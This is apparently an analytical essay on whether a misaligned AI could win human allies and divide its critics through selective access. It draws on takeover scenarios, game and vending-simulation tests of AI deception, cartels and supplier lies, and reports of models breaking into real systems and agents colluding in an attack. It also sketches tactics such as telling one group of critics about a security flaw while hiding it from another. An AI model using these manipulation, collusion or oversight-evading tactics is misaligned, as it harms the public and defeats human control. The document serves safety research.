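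In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argued that countries behind in AI might trade a great deal for the most advanced systems, especially if they distrusted the leading powers. A misaligned AI could offer them some benefits that they could check immediately, and point out that if they refused, another country might accept. "Human factions trying to navigate things for themselves" could then do much of the work of subduing humanity. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman agreed that trust would be a problem, but thought the AI would have many arguments and might make them better than any human politician.

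Holden Karnofsky suggests on his blog, Cold Takes, that AIs could recruit people with sincere promises as well as with threats and deception. They might say that AI will probably end up in charge and will then treat its helpers better. Such a promise faces the commitment problem, since the helpers could not hold the AI to it once it was in charge, though a sufficiently powerful AI could keep it with little sacrifice.

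Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) turns this reasoning into a detailed story. In it, the United States orders the shutdown of a misaligned system called Agent-4, but the system survives and approaches the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that they need not trust it completely, but should trust the United States even less. It promises to help them keep up with American technology, says they can watch what it does and switch it off, and warns that countries that decline will fall behind those that accept.

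The United States makes a rival offer. It threatens trade restrictions against any government that runs Agent-4, and sets aside 15% of US AI computing power for governments that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies also get a limited vote on major decisions about AI. Many governments accept, but more than a dozen, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and cautiously begin using Agent-4 for unimportant tasks.

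Agent-4 presents itself as the lesser evil, as Arab rulers did, and makes each government afraid that others will accept its offer, as the seller does in the exclusive contracts model. It also asks for little at first. But the United States offers selective access too, and wins over many of the governments that might have dealt with Agent-4. Agent-4 later gains control of weapons, so the story is not a case of division without force. The AIs eventually reach a settlement among themselves, and the authoritarian governments that had relied on them fall, having realised too late that the AIs had betrayed them.

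### Leaders who use AI to take power

A company chief or head of state could also supply the force. Most work on this possibility concerns people who use AI to take power, not AIs that use people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with systems that obey only them, build systems that look neutral but are secretly loyal to them, or keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outplan everyone else.

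Automation complicates the comparison with licensed opposition. A ruler buys off moderates because their strikes and protests could do damage. If machines could do the strikers' jobs and had replaced the soldiers who might refuse orders, the ruler would have less reason to reward anyone. Forethought warns that a leader might eventually replace even the people who had helped with the coup. Selective access would therefore matter most earlier, when AI is useful enough for groups to want it but people can still obstruct whoever controls it.

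AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a takeover with almost no open violence. The chief executive of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside, so he secretly makes the company's systems loyal to him. The government sets up a committee to oversee the company. Some members consider seizing more power, but the AI dissuades them by exaggerating the risks. At the AI's urging, the government then merges the company's American rivals into it. The rivals' chiefs are suspicious of the chief executive, but officials attribute this to envy, which is partly true. The AI advises nearly everyone with ambitions, but it gives the chief executive and his allies better advice and sometimes undermines his opponents. He becomes an adviser to a friendly president and gradually fills the other advisers' posts with his own people. By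 then he doesn't need a coup, though he could probably mount one.

Here the AI refuses nobody but gives some groups better advice than others, which can strengthen some and weaken others. A union that received slightly worse advice than the hospitals might never notice, so it would not feel the resentment that open favouritism causes. But if the hospitals did not know they had an advantage, they would not hold back from a campaign for fear of losing it.

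The story makes the strong assumptions that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company is well ahead of the others, and that its chief executive is willing to take over. The project's staff put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way at 2% to 20%, assuming that AIs themselves do not take over. They also think an appropriately concerned government could prevent it, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

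The assumption that the AI is loyal matters most here. AI Futures Project points out that an AI serving the chief executive would look basically identical from outside to one exploiting him. Forethought expects that a coup using secretly misaligned systems might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from its leaders. By then, the leader would have removed the excluded groups for his own reasons and taken the blame, and the AI would inherit a country with little organised opposition. An ambitious leader who understood this would have a selfish reason not to attempt a coup.

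To prevent human coups, Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent bodies and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. These measures would also give groups like the hospitals a second supplier.

### Mixed alliances or AIs against people

A second supplier is useful only if the suppliers act independently, and writers disagree about whether misaligned AIs would. Some expect future conflicts to be between mixed groups of people and AIs. In their view, AIs with different aims would quarrel with one another, as people do, and an AI that feared a rival system might prefer a government as its partner. They therefore see little sense in dividing the world into humans and misaligned AIs. A system that faithfully served North Korea's government would endanger other countries, just as a human army serving that government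 would.

Their strongest argument is that people can promise an AI a reward through courts and contracts, which they intend to preserve. An AI plotting to overthrow those institutions cannot use them to bind its partners, and each plotter knows that the others are willing to lie and break the law. One AI could therefore do well by exposing the rest in return for a secure reward. The reward need not be a large share of the world's resources if the AI values each extra amount less than the one before. In this case, people would be using divide and conquer against AIs.

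*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* takes the opposite view. Its central example is a tribe that meets two industrial nations, which hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. It is a good offer, and the nation considers it. But the two nations' diplomats meet many times before the next meeting with the tribe, and they understand each other's hints and history. To win a point in another dispute, the first nation hints at the tribe's plans. The second becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable, and then makes a better offer of its own. The nations agree to exploit the tribe together, though neither is loyal to the other. The tribe loses because it cannot negotiate as often or as quickly as they can.

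Advanced AIs might have other advantages in dealing with each other. They might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do. They might also inspect one another's code and build a joint successor that would divide the gains as agreed. People could not join such a bargain on equal terms, because they would not know how to check whether the successor served them. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a balance of power between companies or governments with AI offers little protection if the AIs coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

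A reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* objected that colonial powers rarely cooperated. They raced and fought each other while native peoples picked sides, and the choice could matter. The Cherokee, for example, did much better than the Pequot. The reply was to ask how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. Rivalry between powerful outsiders did give weaker peoples some room to bargain, but most of them still lost their independence. So AIs could leave people much worse off even if they failed to cooperate with one another.

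An AI might also make both kinds of alliance. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 first joins forces with a misaligned Chinese system. The two make themselves so dependent on each other that neither can profit by cheating. Both win influence over governments. They later bargain with an American AI that is loyal to its makers and reports the talks to the White House. The other governments hear only about an arms control treaty, not about the AIs' agreement to divide outer space among themselves.

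If AIs remain rivals, each will still need human partners, so the hospitals can more easily believe its promises. But the union and the institute can also find AIs willing to work with them, so no single system can shut them out. If AIs coordinate, they could all refuse the same groups. Exclusion would then be much more like a legal ban, and if the hospitals lost their access, they would have no other AI to turn to.

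People who tried to split the AIs would need to know which ones to believe. In Veld's story, the American system and Agent-4 test each other for misalignment. The American system correctly reports that Agent-4 is dangerous, Agent-4 casts suspicion on the American system in return, and human experts find the results ambiguous. In reality, the evidence might be clearer, such as records of an attempted escape. But an AI that expected others to inform on it would prefer plans that left them little to report.

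### What a scenario can establish

Shulman told Patel that it should not be very hard to describe roughly how a likely outcome could happen. If nobody had managed to write a coherent story in which an AI gains power through human allies, that would have been a reason to doubt the danger. A coherent story shows that the steps fit together and that each participant has a motive, but not how likely the outcome is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Other routes could lead to the same outcome, so the low probability of one route doesn't make the outcome unlikely.

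Authors also choose stories for reasons unrelated to likelihood. Veld thinks the treaty in his story could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he let it hold largely because that was easier to model. He was surprised that his story ended like an earlier scenario from the same group, and could not tell whether the similarity reflected reality or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo, commenting on the story, found its events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

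The conquests are real cases in which people accepted dangerous newcomers as allies against neighbours they hated. But Kokotajlo picked them because they succeeded. When asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, many of them of hunger. Those expeditions never got far enough to test whether they could divide anyone. A fairer estimate of how often this strategy works would need a list of newcomers who looked for allies, including those whom the local peoples united to drive out.

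## What AI systems have done in tests and in use

AI systems have sought allies, though mostly in games and simulated businesses. To divide its critics, an AI would need something to offer them, the skill to make a separate deal with each group, and an inclination to try. It would also help if people who relied on the AI were willing to defend it. Researchers have studied these factors separately, and usually for other reasons.

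### Knowledge as an offer

An AI could offer the hospitals knowledge as well as cheap diagnostic work, and some knowledge is most valuable to whoever gets it first. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. It reduced the expected work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

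Suppose a model found an equally serious flaw in a signature method banks already used. Criminals who learned of it first could forge messages until the banks noticed. A bank that learned of it first could protect itself while its competitors remained exposed, so it would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with whoever told it.

Nobody was exposed in this case because HAWK was not yet in use. People decided who would hear about the flaw. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the attack on July 28. Some people knew earlier than others because they needed time to respond. Researchers at Leiden University had helped design HAWK, and the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the finding as both a sign of AI's promise and a challenge for digital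 security.

A misaligned system could be less even-handed. If it found a flaw in software that both the hospitals and the union used, it could tell the hospitals about the flaw when they asked for advice but not tell the union when it asked. This favouritism would be hard to detect because each group would see only its own conversation.

The advantage might not last long, because the hospitals could pass the warning on or another AI could find the same flaw. The AI also could not take a warning back, though it could threaten to stop sending new ones.

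The hospitals would also have to believe what the AI told them. The attack on HAWK was fairly easy to check, because anyone can run it from start to finish. In the same project, the model took about a week to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A hospital without such experts would have to trust the AI on a claim like that.

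### Separate deals in a conquest game

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI agents bargain with several rivals in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each secretly aims to control two particular regions and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. The two can agree to share information, lend troops or not attack each other, but the game doesn't enforce these agreements.

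Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three AI agents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with AI agents in all four seats. The "reference agents" results in the table are averages over six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some of the six were fairly weak, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the strongest.

| Measure | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
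|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to lend troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Opponents negotiated with, per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

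The paper's introduction gives 73.5% as the share of human negotiations that ended in a deal, but humans closed fewer deals than the agents on either figure. O'Neill and colleagues counted a negotiation as deceptive if an agent's privately recorded reasons for its moves showed that it had meant to mislead an opponent. They had no such record for the human players, and they would also have missed any agent that misled someone without writing down its intention.

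People bargained harder than the AI agents and gave away less. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did while lending more troops and keeping more of its agreements, but it deceived someone in nearly a third of its negotiations. An AI that wanted to divide its critics could use the same mix of cooperation and deception, since a record of kept promises would make an occasional lie easier to believe.

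In one game, the agent playing Yellow turned its opponents against each other. It hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted Blue's help for several more turns, and then attacked Blue to win.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested how much negotiation mattered, using 162 starting positions. The reference agents won 22.2% of games from these positions. An agent that could not negotiate won only 12.3%. One told to deal with a single opponent won 16.7%, though this drop could be due to chance. Telling an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, even though it kept fewer agreements. But the agents it deceived were other AIs, so we can't tell from these results whether people would have been as easy to fool.

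The game measures skill but gives little evidence of inclination, because the instructions encouraged agents to form alliances and told them that only one player could win. Every player therefore knew that each alliance would end, whereas hospitals expect the partnerships they sign to last. The players also had armies, and much of the benefit of dividing opponents came from attacking them afterwards. The best model played only as well as people who were new to the game, but it dates from February 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

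### Giving way to a threat to leave

To divide its opponents skilfully, an AI must also know when to refuse a demand. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on eight aspects of teamwork, including handling conflict. In one task, the model leads one of two groups sharing out food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and has to find the split with the highest combined value for both groups.

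OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed out that its own proposal was worth 42 points in total and the other leader's only 40. The other leader then threatened to walk away, which would have left each group with 5 points, and Astra accepted the 40-point split. It did so in all three runs, and again in all three runs where it had more time to reason. A weaker model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, miscalculated the points but refused to change its position, and the other leader gave in.

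Accepting 40 points may have been sensible, since Astra could not know that the other leader was a script designed to yield. If the chance of a walkout is $q$, holding firm yields $42-32q$ points on average, which is more than 40 only if $q$ is below about 6%. Across all the conflict tasks, the splits that the leading models accepted under pressure were still worth 95% of the best possible total.

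But the models often gave in to pressure. With a cooperative partner, the strongest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in 84% of runs. With a partner who pressured them and threatened to leave, they found it in only 14%. Longer reasoning seemed to make this worse. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy partner in 90% of runs at its default setting and in 96% when it reasoned for longer.

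A system this accommodating would be bad at dividing its opponents, because the hospitals could demand more each time their partnership came up for renewal. But Wu and colleagues told the models to seek the best result for both sides, and an AI with conflicting aims might concede less. In the conquest game, a prompt to negotiate more aggressively cut the share of deals an agent accepted at once from 68.5% to 51.5% and raised its win rate to 30.9%.

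The conflict tasks also show that a threat to leave can extract a concession without force, though in this case the partner made the threat and the AI gave way. The tasks did not test whether people would yield as readily if an AI threatened to end a service.

### Rivals and suppliers in a simulated market

Tests where nobody suggests forming alliances give better evidence about inclination. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location.

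Some models tried to gain power over their rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, while trying to sell snacks, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It wrote in its reasoning that the sales would earn money and create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Such dependence makes losing access more damaging. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it, according to Futurism. It also sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors desperate for stock.

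Other models took advantage of suppliers' inability to check claims with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for each soda but told another that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. An AI could deceive its critics in the same way by telling the union that the hospitals had already settled for very little, though this would work less well on organisations that can contact each other.

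Claude models also formed cartels, in which sellers agree to keep their prices high. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 did this in nine of 12 runs. This shows that models will look for partners when partners are useful, although a cartel unites rivals at the expense of customers rather than dividing them. But according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

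Tests of one model are a weak guide to how the next will behave. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time, though it still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs had never seen one of OpenAI's GPT models lie to a supplier until it tested GPT-6 Sol. An organisation that trusted an AI because of its predecessor's record could therefore be badly wrong.

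All these models pursued a goal the testers had given them, by means that many people would object to. None of them was trying to avoid restrictions on itself, and the rivals they dealt with were other AIs.

### Break-ins during security tests

Some AI systems have done harm outside a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

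Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done, no coordination with other agents, and no goal beyond the exercise. An AI that cultivated the hospitals to escape restrictions would need such a goal, so the incidents are not evidence of alliance-building. They are also only weak evidence against it, because each model was working alone on a technical problem and had nobody to win over.

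The assessment does not cover a separate incident that UK government testers reported. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

Anthropic's handling of the case also shows how hard it is to learn what an AI is inclined to do. In July the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew this judgment. When its researchers changed the record of the most serious incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. When asked about its actions afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if it had been told that no outside observer would see the answer. An AI that changes its account to suit its audience could tell the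 hospitals one thing and the institute another, whether or not it had planned to divide them.

There is some evidence that AIs coordinate with each other. Wu and colleagues write that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents taking a security test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, despite recognising that the attack was outside the exercise. METR attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". If that inclination is common, several systems might deny the same critics access. Yet in Wu and colleagues' own tests, the strongest models passed every test of whether they would report a teammate's misconduct, so an AI that invited another to join a scheme against people might be reported.

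### Users who defended GPT-4o

The clearest case of people defending an AI model began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

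The second announcement set off an organised campaign. A petition to save the model gathered about 21,900 signatures, according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*, and its supporters warned they might cancel their subscriptions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning protests at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Another campaign group, GPT-4o Restoration (2026), prepared a report for the justice departments of California and Delaware.

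The campaign failed to change the decision. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on February 13, although developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

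People defended GPT-4o because they were about to lose something they valued. The model could not punish anyone for staying silent, and there is no sign that it organised the campaign or promised its defenders anything. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the withdrawal and found that 27% expressed emotional attachment, such as treating the model as a companion. Other users had built their work around it and complained of losing a tool without warning. In the campaigners' count of a larger set of posts, the most common reason for keeping the model was a trusted relationship with it (36%), while 18% described trying replacements that did not work for them.

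Both kinds of loyalty could protect a misaligned AI from being switched off. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to its users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Lust-Okar's licensed parties stayed silent to keep a benefit, whereas the users protested against the company that was taking theirs away, and could do so freely because they had little left to lose.

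How far the campaign divided people is also unclear. OpenAI had offered GPT-4o to the public and later to anyone who paid, so nobody had picked out a group of critics to win over. But some users felt at odds with people who didn't share their attachment, and 6% of the demands that GPT-4o Restoration counted were to end the stigma around such relationships.

OpenAI's decision created two tiers by accident, since people who could program kept their access and others lost it. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition started on February 1, demanded affordable access for individuals as well as companies, and an interface for people who cannot code. If selective access divides people easily, the developers should have lost interest in the campaign. The movement described itself as a coalition of users and developers, but nobody seems to have checked whether developers participated less once they knew they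 would keep access to the model.

The people in this campaign were mostly acting on their own behalf, and many were fond of the model. A hospital board would be less likely to campaign for an AI out of affection, but it might still resist a shutdown if its staff had reorganised their work around the system, as some of these users had.

### What remains unmeasured

No published test has let an AI give benefits to some groups of people who want to restrict it and later withdraw those benefits. We therefore do not know how often an AI would favour some of its critics unprompted, or how much the favoured groups would then ease their efforts to restrict it. We do not even know whether AI agents tend to form lasting groups with one another. *Agent Island* (2026), which tests models in multiplayer games, leaves the question of whether clusters of collaborating models emerge to later work.

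An AI could take the leader's place in the adapted form of Cason and Mui's game, in which a player can accept the leader's money and still vote to limit him. In one version the AI could stop its payments at any time, and in another the payments would be permanent. If the paid players supported the limit less often in the first version, the difference would reflect the threat of losing the payments. If they supported it equally rarely in both, gratitude or satisfaction would be a better explanation. The unpaid players should be free to campaign for the limit, since their resentment might hurt the AI more than the payments helped it.

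The AI might still behave differently because it was in an experiment. When Anthropic re-created the most serious of its four incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real situations. An AI that divided people in a laboratory might also be treating the experiment as a game, and one that treated everyone alike might have guessed that researchers were watching.

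## Surveys of the people who would be divided

An AI could divide its critics more easily if they already wanted different things from it. It might satisfy the hospitals while conceding little, and leave the union and the institute campaigning for something the hospitals no longer needed. Recent surveys give some idea of how much such groups already disagree, although nearly all cover only the United States.

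### Shared worry, different reasons

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% of adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, and 9% felt more excited than concerned. 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern has grown fastest among adults under 30, from 31% in 2021 to 55%.

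The percentages depend on how the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Many people choose a middle answer if they can, but in all five surveys more people were negative than positive.

Both parties share this wariness, though Democrats express it more often. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on the pace of AI development by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) covers regulation and data centres. The table shows their results alongside those from Pew's question about daily life.

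| View | Dates in 2026 | Sample | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| AI is developing too quickly in the US | September 24–28 | 2,140 | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 61% | 69% | 54% |

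In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. An AI that wanted to split this public along party lines would therefore do better to stir up arguments about those issues than about protecting workers.

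The Annenberg researchers asked whether AI would do good or harm in 13 areas. People were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one, followed by children's safety online and then employment. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good (57%) than harm (16%). The hospitals in the running example do work close to medical research, so they could defend a partnership with the AI more easily than a school could.

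People who oppose the same thing may also have little else in common. In March, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Seventy-one percent of adults were opposed, and 48% of adults were strongly opposed. When Gallup asked for reasons in April, half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, especially water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electricity bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself.

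A company could satisfy many of these people without changing its AI, by paying for the electricity and recycling the water, or by building somewhere else. Building elsewhere would please one town by burdening another, much as the seller in the contract model profits from the buyer it doesn't pay. But it would be hard to find a town that wanted the data center. Opposition ran from 63% in the West to 76% in the Midwest, and a survey of about 3,200 adults for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* put it at 65% nationally.

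Authors, artists and publishers care intensely about copyright, but a national sample of this size includes too few of them to show much about their views. These surveys also rarely ask about concentrated power by name. The closest questions are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. Seventy-four percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fifty-two percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 52% might be receptive to a misaligned AI that offered to help them against the companies.

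Quinnipiac also asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question itself raises the idea of extinction, so some of them may never have worried about it before being asked. But if we take the figures at face value, 73% are concerned about survival and, in the Pew survey, 71% expect job losses. At least 44% of adults must then hold both views, so people who fear for their jobs and people who fear losing control of AI can't be two separate groups.

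### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of AI companies think talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, the institute's warnings would weaken the union's campaign even if no AI interfered. This would resemble the split that Park and Tegmark model between present and future victims.

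Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real ones into a single style. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

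The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about catastrophe differed from those of the control group. Capability was rated from 1 to 5 and everything else from 1 to 10. "Clear" marks differences that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.28 (clear) | – | +0.25 (clear) |
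| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18 (clear) | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so one or two odd results were to be expected. In the third experiment, every group, including the people who had just read about catastrophes, also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

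So an AI could not rely on frightening headlines to distract the union's members from staffing. They could take the institute's warnings seriously and stay just as angry about their jobs. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid surveys, and Roser warns that samples of volunteers can badly misrepresent the public. That problem matters less for a comparison between randomly assigned groups than it would for an estimate of how many people are worried.

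The experiments are less informative about organisations, because participants could express one concern without giving up the other, whereas a union with one spare organiser has to choose which campaign she works on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the result does not show how institutions set their agendas or where funding and regulators' attention go.

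The two worries may also differ in how well they move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, most of a movement's active support comes from people whose demands an AI could partly meet. It could offer safer products for children or help for displaced workers, and the institute might then be left campaigning almost alone, even though nobody had stopped believing its warnings.

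### A broad coalition with a short demand

Organised opposition to AI is already politically mixed. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that scientists and public figures called on October 22, 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

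*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as signatories alongside Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute.

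The signatories gave different reasons. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and sell advertising. People this different could sign together because the demand is two lines long and leaves out jobs, copyright and data centres. Most of them also gave up very little by signing. Their agreement is good evidence that they can cooperate on one request, but weak evidence that they would stay united if somebody offered strict rules for children's products to those who share Gordon-Levitt's concerns and nothing to the others.

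Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Bannon, progressives, unions and religious groups endorsed a declaration with 34 principles. Agreeing on a text this long is harder than agreeing on a short one, and the principles cover concentrated power and corporate accountability as well as human control. Other alliances have focused more on present harms. The AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* reports that more than 90 labour, environmental justice and consumer groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" against the White House's plan, which they called a handout to the technology industry.

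Some critics of AI companies work for them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Employees depend on their company's goodwill more than almost anyone, but senior executives also signed the request, which suggests that signing carried little risk.

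### Using what one distrusts

Many people already use AI from companies they don't trust. The Next Web (2026) reports on a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 49% used AI chatbots and 59% distrusted the companies. At least 8% of adults must be in both groups, and probably many more. Distrust alone would not stop everyone from accepting a useful service.

It is less clear whether the service then changes their opinions. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and several other differences. Using AI may reassure people, or those who are less worried may use it more. But heavy users opposed local data centres almost as often as non-users did (60% against 64%). A hospital director might similarly come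 to like the AI that reads her scans and still object to what it was doing to her staff.

People also accept things they dislike if the terms improve. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. When a proposed local data centre came without AI rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety rules attached, opposition fell to 38% and 47% would accept it. More control over AI won these voters over, but a misaligned system could hardly offer that.

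Small sums of money can also affect support. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a local data centre, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill. This poll found far less opposition than the others, so the drop in support is more informative than the initial 37%.

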